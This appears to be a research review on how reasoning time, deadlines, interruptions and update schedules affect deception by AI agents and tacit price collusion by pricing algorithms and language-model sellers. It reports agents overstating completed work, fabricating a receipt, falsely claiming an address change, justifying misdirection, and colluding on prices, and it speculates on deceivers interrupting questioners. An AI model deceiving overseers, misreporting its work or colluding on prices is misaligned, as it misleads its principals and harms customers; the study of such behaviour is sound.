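Reasoning time could affect both whether a model chooses to lie and how good its lies are. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied the choice to lie in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave models everyday dilemmas with two options, a deceptive one and an honest one that involved some loss. In one example, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

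The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately. Reasoning raised the probability of the honest option in all the model families tested, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. In Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning helped, but it made almost no difference whether the reasoning level was low, medium or high. Asking a model to reason had some effect even before it had written any reasoning, so the extra time cannot account for the whole change.

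People tend to do the opposite. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which time pressure made people more honest, presumably because honesty is intuitive and a profitable lie takes some thought. The human result would suggest that a turn-based test, with its unlimited time, encourages lying, but Yuan and colleagues' results with models suggest that it discourages lying.

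The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect. Yuan and colleagues showed another model the reasoning with the final decision cut off and asked it to predict the answer. Its predictions were correct about 97% of the time when the decision was honest, but 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, followed by an unexpected decision to deceive.

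Yuan and colleagues propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question or sampling a new answer changed deceptive recommendations to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They also took pairs of reasoning traces that ended in the same kind of answer and gradually blended the model's internal states from one to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer held throughout all 192 paths between honest traces, but throughout only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. Qwen 3 4B showed no such difference until the researchers added noise. On this account, a long chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to change its answer, and a deceptive answer is more likely to change than an honest one.

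These models were recommending deception to a user rather than carrying it out. Both options were given to them, and nobody would question their answer afterwards. They therefore didn't have to construct an alibi, the task where extra time should help a liar most.

Results from a competitive game point in the opposite direction. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player gains an advantage by misleading the opponent about its choice. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason misrepresented their choices substantially more than other models did, especially when deception benefited them. However, the comparison is between different models, and reasoning models usually receive more training of other kinds too.

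*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found something similar for cooperation. The reasoning model o1 contributed less to group projects than GPT-4o and made the groups it played in do worse. An agent can refuse to cooperate without deceiving anyone, so this supports the Matching Pennies result only indirectly.

The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues present honesty as a moral choice, so longer thinking gives a model more opportunity to consider the moral side. In Matching Pennies, lying is simply a good move, which a model is more likely to find if it thinks longer. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the same model's reasoning length in both kinds of task.

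More reasoning can also help a model excuse a deception it has noticed. In *Trilemma* (2026), pairs of agents must agree on who takes which task, and often both pursue the same one. Of the 135 agents that pursued it, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected their counterpart without making a specific false claim. Agents often noticed in their reasoning that they were being deceptive and then justified it. Many of those that only misdirected described their behaviour as honest because they had invented nothing.

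Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily make a deceiver more successful. *Lies We Can See* (2026) puts agents in a simulated world where an imposter has to eliminate crewmates without exposing itself. When the researchers switched a GPT-5-mini imposter to high reasoning effort, its win rate fell from 58% to 21% (5 of 24 matches). In its plans, it repeatedly put off a kill until there were no witnesses, while the crewmates got on with their missions. Only two of its five wins included a successful kill, and the other three came when the match reached its maximum number of steps. The imposter lost because it waited too long within the game, not because it took too long to think. It might have done even worse in a world that kept moving while it reasoned.

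### Urgent instructions and real deadlines

Experimenters can also put an agent under time pressure, most easily through the prompt. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral tasks with versions that gave the agent a reason to deceive, and found more deception in those versions for all three types of task. In one cybersecurity case, the prompt urged the agent to report its progress immediately and warned that it would be penalized for honestly reporting that the code was unmodified. The agent understood the defect but overstated how much of the work it had done.

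The agent in that case was told to hurry, but nothing limited how long it could reason. The prompt also combined urgency with a penalty for honesty, and the penalty alone might have produced the false report.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two agents negotiated a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words per minute. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, they also saw the number of seconds left with every message.

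GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when given only the time limit and in 97 of 300 when also shown the remaining time. The same agents agreed in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, so lack of bargaining skill doesn't explain the failures. Their messages in the timed negotiations averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds of speech, so five messages would have fitted into even the shortest time limit. The agents mostly failed to notice that they had to settle before time ran out.

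In a deception test with a deadline, an agent that saves its alibi or evidence for the end may run out of time and seem to be withholding it.

Sehgal and colleagues measured deals rather than honesty. Their speaking delay covered only the words of a message, so under that rule agents could reason at length without adding to the delay. However, the time the model actually took to generate its answers may also have counted.

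None of these experiments varies the time available in a conversation and measures honesty. Yuan and colleagues vary the length of reasoning, but nobody is waiting for the answer, so the model may take far longer than a conversation would allow. The Gemma 3 27B traces that they asked another model to read averaged 1,237 words, or about 1,600 tokens. At an illustrative 100 tokens per second, the model would take 16 seconds to write one. Human turns last about two seconds, so people talking at their normal pace would take about seven turns in that time. An agent that has to keep up would have to shorten its reasoning. It might then lie more often, because it stops before reaching the honest answer that longer reasoning tends to produce, or lie less convincingly, because it has no time to check its story.

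## Interruptions and messages that arrive mid-task

The longer an agent reasons, the more likely it is that something new will arrive before it finishes. In this report, an interruption is any message or event that reaches an agent before it has finished its current message or task, even if it doesn't stop the agent. Examples include a note that sits unread while the agent completes its answer and a customer talking over a voice agent. Whether the agent has read the new message matters in a deception test, because an agent can't conceal something it hasn't read.

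### Three ways to deliver a message

Most agents work in cycles. A program sends the model its context, which contains the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier actions. The model reasons, then writes a message or calls a tool, and the program starts the next cycle with the result. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) attributes this pattern to training language models on turn-based conversations. The model normally sees only the context it received at the start of a cycle, so the program has three options when a message arrives mid-cycle.

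The software running the agent can queue a message until the current step ends. Claude Code does this when it shows a busy agent a colleague's message between tool calls. The agent completes the step without knowing the message exists.

When a message arrives during a step, the software running the agent can cancel the step, add the message to the context and call the model again. The agent then responds with the new information, but the recipient may already have received the beginning of the agent's cancelled message.

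An agent system can also add the message to the context while the model is still writing, which takes special software. As a model reads and writes, it stores its internal state for each piece of text and uses these stored states to produce the next piece. AsyncLLM, a framework by Yakushev and colleagues, splits the stored states into blocks that several processes running the same model can read and write at the same time. For example, one process can reason about a problem while another reads the unfinished reasoning and summarizes it for the user. New input can reach the agent the same way, without waiting for the current reasoning to end.

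Some programming agents also accept extra instructions while they work, but Yakushev and colleagues note that the developers haven't disclosed exactly how. A researcher testing such an agent can't tell from the transcript whether it read a correction before writing its next sentence.

### Lies and outdated statements

Suppose an agent is testing a program and has to report to an overseer:

- **0 seconds:** The agent runs the tests, and all of them pass.
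- **5 seconds:** It starts writing its report.
- **8 seconds:** A colleague's message arrives. The colleague has changed the login code, and two tests now fail.
- **Soon afterwards:** The overseer receives a report that all tests pass.

The report is false in every case, but what the agent knew depends on how the program handled the message.

| What the program does at 8 seconds | What the agent has read when it writes the claim | What the false claim could be |
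|---|---|---|
| Queues the message | Only the old test results | An outdated statement |
| Cancels the step and starts again | The old results and the colleague's message | A lie or a mistake |
| Adds the message to the context at once | The message too, if it writes the claim after 8 seconds | Outdated if written before 8 seconds, otherwise a lie or a mistake |

If the program queues the message, the agent reads it one step later. By then the overseer has a false belief that the agent could correct. If the agent deliberately leaves it uncorrected, it is withholding information from that point on, even though its report was honest. A test that only checks individual messages will miss this, while one that compares the report with the final state of the code will find deception but date it too early.

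An outdated statement can also be a deliberate deception. An agent could write an accurate report, wait until a colleague's change has made it false, and then send it.

Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) give an example without deception in *Async-RBench*. One agent reports that a code base has passed its tests. Another agent then cleans up the code, but no message marks the report as out of date. An overseer who later found the untested release beside a report of passing tests might well suspect the first agent of deception.

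As with slow replies in a live chat, researchers can tell these cases apart only if they log what the agent had read. Zeng and colleagues use a suitable standard in their benchmark. They count a result as presented only once the program has included it in a call to the model.

### What agent protocols support

Two widely used protocols govern much of this traffic. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) distinguishes the Model Context Protocol, which standardizes how an agent uses a tool or resource, from the Agent2Agent protocol, which standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both.

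Google published Agent2Agent in April 2025, and its maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, one agent sends another a message, and the recipient either replies directly or opens a task. A task can run for a long time before it ends in completion, failure, cancellation or rejection. It can also pause because the recipient needs more information or authorization. The specification calls this state "interrupted", but it is closer to the opposite of an interruption as defined here, because the working agent stops and requests the incoming message.

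By default, the agent that delegated the task waits until the task ends or pauses. It can also carry on with other work and get updates by asking for the task's status at intervals, keeping a connection open to receive a stream of events, or registering an address to which the other agent sends notifications. The choice affects how quickly the delegating agent learns about changes.

The delegating agent can send further messages or request cancellation while the task is running, but the recipient doesn't have to accept the messages, and the task may finish anyway. The protocol treats agents as opaque, so neither sees the other's memory or plans. The sender therefore can't check whether a correction is waiting in a queue or has already reached the model.

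The A2A Protocol specification also warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. An agent that loses its connection may miss status messages, and the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history. A researcher who uses that history as a transcript could conclude that an agent withheld a message that was actually lost. Notifications can also arrive twice, which could make an agent seem to insist on a claim it made only once.

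The Model Context Protocol has moved further from live interruption. In the version released on July 28, 2026, a tool's server no longer needs an open two-way connection to ask a question during a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server returns a result marked as requiring input, and the agent's program repeats the original call with the answer attached. For long jobs, an optional extension lets the program check progress at intervals and supply more input. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, such a job can still finish after the server acknowledges a request to cancel it.

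Programs can subscribe to notifications of some changes, but they track the progress of a long job mainly by checking its status repeatedly. If a program checks every 30 seconds, its agent may repeat a claim that has been false for half a minute. Both protocols specify how information travels between programs, but each program's developers decide when the model sees it.

### Tests with events that arrive mid-task

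Four recent sets of experiments include interruptions or messages that arrive mid-task. They measure task success, how much the agents communicate, or how well a conversation flows. None of them measures deception, but they show how agents with no reason to deceive can make false statements, miss deadlines or fall silent.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios that places agents in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Events can occur while the agent works. For example, an agent that has arranged to view a property with a friend has to update the calendar if the friend later suggests another time. The program queues notifications and adds them to the context before the next call to the model. The clock keeps running while the model generates text.

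GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. When the researchers removed the delay caused by generating text, it completed 34.4% of them. At minimal effort, it completed only 5.2% of the time-sensitive tasks, and its score on tasks that require a long series of actions fell from 69.2% to 31.9%.

These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. But time still passes while an agent reasons, so any agent that reasons for longer than the situation allows will have the same problem. An agent that promises to order a taxi within three minutes and is still reasoning after four has broken its promise, but it may have made the promise sincerely.

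Async-RBench tests how agents respond to results that arrive while they are working. A main agent divides each of 200 tasks among subagents and continues working while they run. A controller holds the subagents' results and releases them one at a time, so that the most important one arrives after the main agent has done work it might affect. The tasks cover eight kinds of event, with 25 tasks for each. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement to buy something for $42, and the agent should keep the agreement.

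The response score gives equal weight to how the agent handled the event and to the outcome:

response score = 100 × (process + outcome) / 2

The process and outcome scores each range from 0 to 1. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra made the changes that a late result required and kept the work that was still valid, but never properly checked the revision. It therefore got 2/3 for process and 1 for outcome, for an overall score of 83.3 out of 100.

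Such high scores were unusual. Across nine agents, the averages ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The agents did worst with duplicate reports (8.6) and failed subagents (12.2). They completed 26.0% of tasks when results arrived one by one and 29.7% when all arrived together at the end. All nine did worse with staggered results. Telling three agents to rebuild their plans after every result raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

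An agent scored zero if it finished before the crucial result reached it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this score doesn't distinguish agents that never saw the result from agents that mishandled it. In a deception test, the same rule would penalize an agent for leaving out something it had never read.

Even agents that had read a result often failed to act on it, so a false report from an informed agent may still be a mistake. Other errors are harder to excuse. In a sample of 106 runs, the researchers found that one agent made up a missing receipt and another presented an analysis of a program's code as if it came from running the program. Both agents could have recognized these errors without waiting for a message, although that doesn't prove they meant to mislead anyone.

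The researchers also replayed what three of the models did without access to the late result. These replays scored between 3.7 and 16.1, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 when the models had read it. A deception test could use the same comparison. If an agent writes the same report with and without the colleague's message, it may have overlooked the message or chosen to suppress it, and more evidence is needed to tell which.

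### Interruption in mid-sentence

In those two benchmarks, the agent receives new information only at its next step, but in spoken conversation new information can interrupt it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning goods or changing a flight. A language model plays the customer and decides every two seconds whether to interrupt. When it interrupts, the program discards the speech the agent has prepared but not yet delivered.

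GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. On the retail tasks, the researchers also ran a test that added only turn-taking effects, which lowered average success by 7 percentage points. The changes ranged from a 14-point loss for OpenAI's agent to a 4-point gain for xAI's. These changes can't be attributed to interruptions alone, because the customer also coughed, murmured agreement and spoke to other people.

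One agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", when it had made no change. In a deception test, this would look like a lie about completed work. Ray and colleagues classify it as a hallucination, and such claims also occurred in conversations without interruptions. In another conversation, the agent stopped talking when the customer interrupted to answer its question, but then said nothing for five seconds. Like the slow replies in Werewolf, this silence could be mistaken for evasion.

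In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), agents can cut one another off in text. The speaker sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens, and after each chunk the listener decides whether to interrupt. If it does, the speaker stops and the listener responds. The Werewolf agents, by contrast, "interrupt" by posting before the player whom the others expect to answer, which doesn't cut a message short.

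The researchers tried this in a guessing game, in meeting scheduling and in debates. Listeners that were only given the option to interrupt did so too soon. In meeting scheduling, they cut in after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had about 3.8 chunks. Conversations grew from 11.5 to 15.0 messages because the agents had to ask for what they had missed. In the guessing game, average success fell from 75.8% to 58.2%. In a separate check, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

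The researchers simulated how conversations would continue after each possible interruption to teach models better timing. They labelled an interruption as good if it saved tokens without reducing task success, then trained models on those labels. Their method, HandRaiser, cut the tokens used for communication by 32.2% on average, with similar or better task success. Asking speakers to be concise, without any interruptions, saved about 27.5% by the same calculation.

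### What interruption might do to deception

Interrupting a lying agent could expose a story that it hasn't finished preparing. Suppose a detective interrupts a suspect's alibi to ask which room the suspect was in. The suspect has to add a detail before checking whether it fits the story. This works only if the suspect has little time to think. In a turn-based test, the program cancels the suspect's message and then waits while the model reasons about the question, so the interruption gives the suspect another chance to prepare.

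The evidence for this prediction is indirect. People's prepared lies are slightly harder to detect than unprepared ones, and Gaia2 shows that an agent that depends on long reasoning can fail when the clock is running. But pressure also makes honest agents less accurate. If interrupted agents often contradict themselves by mistake, a contradiction is weaker evidence of lying.

An interruption could also cut off a truthful explanation. If a Villager begins, "I was outside the house at midnight because the Doctor asked me to keep watch", and the accuser interrupts after "midnight", the others hear what sounds like a confession. The evidence for this risk is better, at least among cooperative agents. Listeners in the guessing game interrupted too early and did worse as a result. The voice agents could also lose their place when nobody was trying to stop them. OpenAI's correctly ignored only 6%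 of the coughs, murmurs and side remarks that called for no response.

Cut-off messages also complicate scoring, because a judge who reads only the words that got through may label the Villager's statement a misleading omission. A voice agent's program may still have the discarded speech, which would show that the explanation was coming, but an agent that stops generating when interrupted leaves no such record.

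A deceiver could interrupt a detective before it asks a damaging question. The same training method that teaches agents to save tokens could presumably teach this, if agents were rewarded for avoiding detection. The closest evidence comes from a version of the scheduling task in which all three agents could interrupt. With HandRaiser, the average round shrank from 103 to 64 tokens, but the number of rounds rose from about 13 to 20. Success did not fall, but these agents were all trying to schedule the same meetings. An agent that wanted to avoid a question might benefit from having more, shorter rounds.

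A deceiver could also distract a colleague without interrupting it. The agents in Async-RBench handled repeated reports badly, so resending an old message might waste a colleague's time or lead it to redo finished work, even if everything in the message was true. The experimenters' controller sent the benchmark's duplicates, so they don't show whether agents would try this.

The debates in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* come closest to a test of deception because one side must argue for a wrong answer. Only the moderator, who picks the winner, can interrupt. Moderators chose the correct side 58.3% of the time without interruptions and 62.0% with HandRaiser, but the reported spreads are 3.2 and 7.5 points, so this isn't a clear improvement. Untrained moderators who could also interrupt were right 59.5% of the time. These success rates don't separate the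 benefit of stopping a misleading argument from the harm of stopping a truthful one.

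## Simultaneous and staggered moves in tests of price collusion

Sellers can collude without sending each other messages, because each can see the others' prices and respond with its own. Experiments on pricing programs can therefore test the timing of moves without a conversation complicating the result. These experiments measure prices and profits, not deception. A shop that coordinates high prices with its rivals harms its customers without telling them anything false.

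### Tacit collusion and the collusion index

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. At the competitive price, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Both would earn more at the monopoly price, which is the price a single owner of both shops would choose. But each could then gain by undercutting the other. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. It usually depends on punishment. If one shop cuts its price, the other cuts too, and both later return to the high price.

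Researchers often summarize the outcome in a collusion index. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, calculate it from the two firms' average profit:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when both firms charge the competitive price and 1 when both charge the monopoly price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, calculate it from prices instead of profits, which gives different values. Both teams simulate a market in which a unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. If both firms charge the price halfway between these two, the index is 0.5 when calculated from prices and 0.71 when calculated from profits.

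A high profit index doesn't prove that sellers are colluding. If two sellers chose at random from the 15 prices that Conjeaud and colleagues allow in their main experiments, the index would be about 0.4, because most of those prices are above the competitive one. Researchers therefore also force one seller to cut its price and check whether the other punishes it.

### Why reaction speed matters

A seller that undercuts its rival gains from it only until the rival reacts. Let D be the seller's profit per unit of time while it undercuts, C its profit while both collude, and N its profit once both compete. Suppose the rival reacts at a random moment, at an average rate L, so the average wait is 1/L. The seller discounts future profit at rate r, so profit at time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much as profit now.

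If the seller keeps colluding, its future profit is worth C/r today. If it undercuts, it earns D until the rival reacts and N forever after. Averaged over the possible reaction times, a share L/(L + r) of the discounted future comes after the reaction and r/(L + r) comes before it. Undercutting is therefore worth

[D × r/(L + r) + N × L/(L + r)] / r

Colluding is at least as profitable when C is no smaller than the expression in square brackets, which simplifies to

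L/(L + r) ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With D = 15, C = 10 and N = 6, the right-hand side is 5/9, so L must be at least 1.25r. If L equals r, undercutting is worth as much as a steady profit of 10.5, which is more than the 10 from colluding. If L is twice r, undercutting is worth a steady 9, which is less than colluding earns.

Ordinary businesses can easily meet this condition. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a rival that reacted once every eight years on average would be fast enough in this example. The rival must react faster if the seller cares mainly about the near future. At a discount rate of 1 per day, it has to react within about 19 hours on average.

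The derivation assumes that the rival sees the price cut, that both sellers expect the punishment, and that competition lasts forever once it starts. It also leaves out agreements that sellers keep after they no longer have an incentive to.

Theoretical work on pricing software uses the same idea. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, attribute collusion to two properties of algorithms: they respond quickly, and they commit a seller to a way of responding for a while. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes a model in which a firm may choose to reprice more slowly than its rival. The slower firm earns less than its rival, but its slowness helps keep both firms' profits above the competitive level.

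People also cooperate more when they can respond quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Colluding sellers face the same problem. When players could change their choice at any moment during a 60-second game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. When Friedman and Oprea divided the game into eight subperiods, cooperation was less than half as common, and in games with a single choice it was close to zero. In further experiments, cooperation rose as the subperiods became shorter.

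This fits the derivation, because a player who defects gains less if the other can respond within a second. But continuous play let players react sooner and also no longer required them to move simultaneously. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the effect of fast reactions than for the effect of staggered moves.

### Moving together and taking turns

Most simulations of algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation it can distinguish. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each move, it adjusts the estimate for the price it charged, using the profit it earned and the highest estimate for the next situation.

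*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provided the standard version of the experiment, in which programs set prices simultaneously in every period. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), the programs took turns instead, so each responded to a price the other had already set. They could settle on a collusive price when there were few possible prices, but as the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly moved through price cycles that were still above the competitive level on average.

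So collusion doesn't depend on simultaneous moves. The two studies can't show which schedule encourages it more, because they also differ in how demand responds to prices. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Klein used linear demand, while the standard experiment used a different model. Both schedules are also completely regular. A program's rival always moves at the same time in one and next in the other, whereas a real shop may change its price because its stock is low or visits to its website have surged.

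### Two programs on random clocks

Conjeaud and colleagues replaced the regular schedule with a separate random clock for each program, which determines when it updates its price. Whenever one program updates, the other also updates with probability q. At q = 0 the clocks are independent and the programs almost never move together, while at q = 1 they always do. In a real market, q could be the share of events that affect both sellers, such as a surge in demand, rather than only one, such as a seller running low on stock. The operator of an online platform that processes price changes could choose q.

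The researchers tested three levels of information:

- **No memory.** The program has one estimate for each price and does not take the rival's price into account.
- **Average price.** It sees the average price its rival has charged since its own last update.
- **Current price.** It sees what the rival is charging now.

In the last two cases, the program also uses its own previous price. At q = 1 the two are identical, because the rival's price never changes between the program's updates.

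**Programs without memory** colluded only when their updates were sufficiently synchronized. Conjeaud and colleagues gave them 20 possible prices and averaged 100 runs for each combination of q and exploration rate, which is how often the program tries a random price. With prices limited to this set, a competitive outcome could have an index of up to 0.043, so the researchers treated anything below that as non-collusive. At any exploration rate, the index rose with q, and at q = 0 the results were comparable to competition. Very frequent exploration also raised the index, but only because random choices included more high prices.

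Programs that saw an average price colluded at high values of q but not at low ones. With independent clocks, the index was barely higher than for programs that priced at random, and the researchers found hardly any punishment of price cuts.

Programs that saw the current price kept colluding throughout. Their index also rose with q, but it was very high even at q = 0, and they consistently punished price cuts.

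To detect punishment, the researchers forced price cuts on trained programs and recorded the next 30 updates. They measured how far these price paths were from one another and from those of untrained programs, ignoring differences in how quickly two programs followed the same pattern. At q = 1, the average distance was around 13 between two trained reactions and 22 between a trained and an untrained one. At q = 0, trained programs that saw only average prices were hard to distinguish from untrained ones.

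The experiments with memory used 15 possible prices and only 10 runs for each value of q, so the large differences between information levels are more reliable than small differences between neighbouring values of q.

### How programs without memory collude

It may seem odd that programs can collude without seeing each other's prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain this as "spontaneous coupling", in which the programs' estimates become linked because each program's profit depends on what both do. With just a high price and a low price, it works as follows:

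1. Both programs charge the high price and earn good profits, which raises their estimates for that price.
2. One program tries the low price at random and finds that it pays. It keeps undercutting, and the other soon does the same.
3. With both charging the low price, profits fall, and so do the estimates for the low price. The estimates for the high price stay put, because each program adjusts only the estimate for the price it is charging.
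4. In both programs, the low price's estimate falls below the high price's at about the same time. Both return to the high price, and the cycle starts again.

The last step fails when the programs update at different times. One program switches to the high price while its rival is still charging the low one. It loses customers, lowers its estimate for the high price and returns to the low price before its rival has tried the high one.

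Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the update schedule partway through a simulation. Two programs without memory first updated simultaneously 100,000 times, alternating between cooperation and competition. The researchers then had each program update on its own independent clock. Their profit estimates fell steadily, and the programs ended up charging the low price most of the time.

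The third step also explains a confusing term in this literature. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes use "asynchronous updating" for a learning rule under which a program adjusts only the estimate for the action it took. A "synchronous" learner adjusts all its estimates, including those for prices it didn't charge. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites their evidence that asynchronous updating is a root cause of collusion. This is compatible with Conjeaud and colleagues' finding that asynchronous timing hampers collusion, because their programs used the asynchronous learning rule at every value of q.

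"Synchrony" is ambiguous too. Conjeaud and colleagues note that another recent paper uses the term to mean how often programs choose the same action, regardless of when they choose it.

### Why faster reactions can help and asynchrony can hurt

Conjeaud and colleagues varied whether the programs moved together, not how quickly they reacted. Their study therefore doesn't test whether collusion thrives when sellers can respond at any moment, as one might expect if quick punishment makes it stable. They ran the simulations for longer at low values of q, so that each program made about a million updates on average in every condition. With independent clocks, each program still had one opportunity to react, on average, for every update its rival made.

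That was easily fast enough. The programs with memory weighted profit one update later at 95% of profit now, which makes L about 20 times r and L/(L + r) about 0.95. In this market, a seller earns about 0.41 if it undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price, 0.34 if both collude and 0.22 if both compete. These profits put the threshold for L/(L + r) at about 0.39.

The obstacle to collusion was a lack of information about the rival's price. A program without memory can't punish a price cut because it never receives that price. A program that receives an average may miss a recent cut. Suppose its rival charges 1.90 for nine tenths of the time between updates and then drops to 1.50. The average is 1.86, which suggests a cut of about one step on the price list when the real cut was about nine. The derivation assumes that the rival detects the cut, and the programs that received current prices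 did keep colluding with independent clocks.

The derivation also covers only whether collusion would last once both sellers expected punishment. The simulations test whether two programs that start out knowing nothing will learn to punish.

*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) separates the effects of slow repricing and outdated information. Two Q-learning programs repriced either every period or every third period, and saw their rival's price from either one or four periods earlier. Tadigotla also varied whether production costs fell and whether the firms were identical, and ran 60 simulated markets in each of the 16 conditions. The outcome measure was consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay, which falls as prices rise.

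Tadigotla found no clear sign that outdated information changed the effect of slower repricing. For identical firms with falling costs, the estimate was −0.00025 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.039), so a meaningful effect in either direction is still possible. Average consumer surplus was below the competitive benchmark in all 16 conditions. With constant costs and identical firms, it was between 0.539 and 0.566 under all four timing rules.

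The derivation suggests that such short delays should matter little. Even with the slowest combination, a program could respond to a price cut after six periods, and profit six periods away was worth 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of profit now. But both firms always repriced in the same periods, so the experiment doesn't test staggered moves.

Learning time limits what we can infer about real firms from any of these simulations. A program that repriced once a day would need more than 2,700 years to make a million updates. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to be relevant to a firm's objective. This objection may apply less to newer methods. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), programs based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs. These programs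 also set prices simultaneously, and the study leaves sequential pricing to future work.

### Petrol prices in Western Australia and Germany

Governments have set timing rules for real sellers too. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to update their prices simultaneously, once a day, so that drivers can compare them more easily. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, its effects have long been disputed, but most academic studies point to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also set up a scheme to inform drivers about prices but did not require simultaneous updates, and the researchers cite evidence that it increased competition.

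Conjeaud and colleagues take FuelWatch as a warning against combining transparency with synchronized prices. Daily updates give a station that undercuts its rivals a full day of extra sales, but according to the derivation, delaying punishment by a day hardly weakens the threat for a business that plans years ahead. A fixed daily schedule may also make it easier for stations to follow one another's price increases.

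The simulations don't fully explain the contrast. In the model, programs that see current prices keep colluding even when they update at independent times. If German stations could see one another's current prices, the model would predict that staggered updates did little to protect drivers from collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also cites a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins where all the local competitors had adopted them. The two countries' markets differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

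As a remedy, Conjeaud and colleagues suggest randomly varying when pricing programs update. Their results imply that this would work best if the programs couldn't see current prices. They also suggest that online platforms give the programs competitors' prices averaged over time instead of current prices.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt changed how high prices went, partly because of concern about starting a price war. Studies that build on this work have mostly kept its schedule, in which all sellers set prices simultaneously in every period.

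Keppo and colleagues used it to test differences between sellers. They told agents running DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to maximize profit over either a long or a short horizon. Two agents with long horizons set prices about 22% above the competitive level, a mixed pair about 10% above it, and two with short horizons roughly at it. When one of two agents had less data on its competitor's past prices, the markup was 7%. These results fit the derivation, in which collusion fails if a seller discounts the future too heavily or can't see its rival's price cuts.

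One agent can also lead when all of them move at once. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model kept its price high from period to period and the smaller one followed, which raised prices by 21%. Keppo and colleagues mention that real firms update at different frequencies but did not test this.

Bichler and colleagues came closer to varying the schedule. In most of their experiments, agents running Gemini 3 Flash chose a price every period, but in some they chose only once every 50 periods. Choosing less often barely affected collusion when the agents had a full record of past prices, including their rival's. On the price index, agents that named a single price scored 1.09 when they chose every period and 1.00 when they chose every 50. Agents that gave a probability for each possible price scored 1.07 and 1.04. Bichler and colleagues attribute the values slightly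 above 1 to how they set the scale, not to prices above the monopoly level. Two neighbouring prices on the agents' list were equally profitable for the sellers together, and they set 1 at the lower price.

The agents with longer intervals also received a longer history, so more than the timing changed. Bichler and colleagues scored only the last 100 periods of each run, when each agent made just two decisions, and they warn against reading these values closely. Both agents apparently decided in the same periods, so they reacted more slowly but still moved simultaneously.

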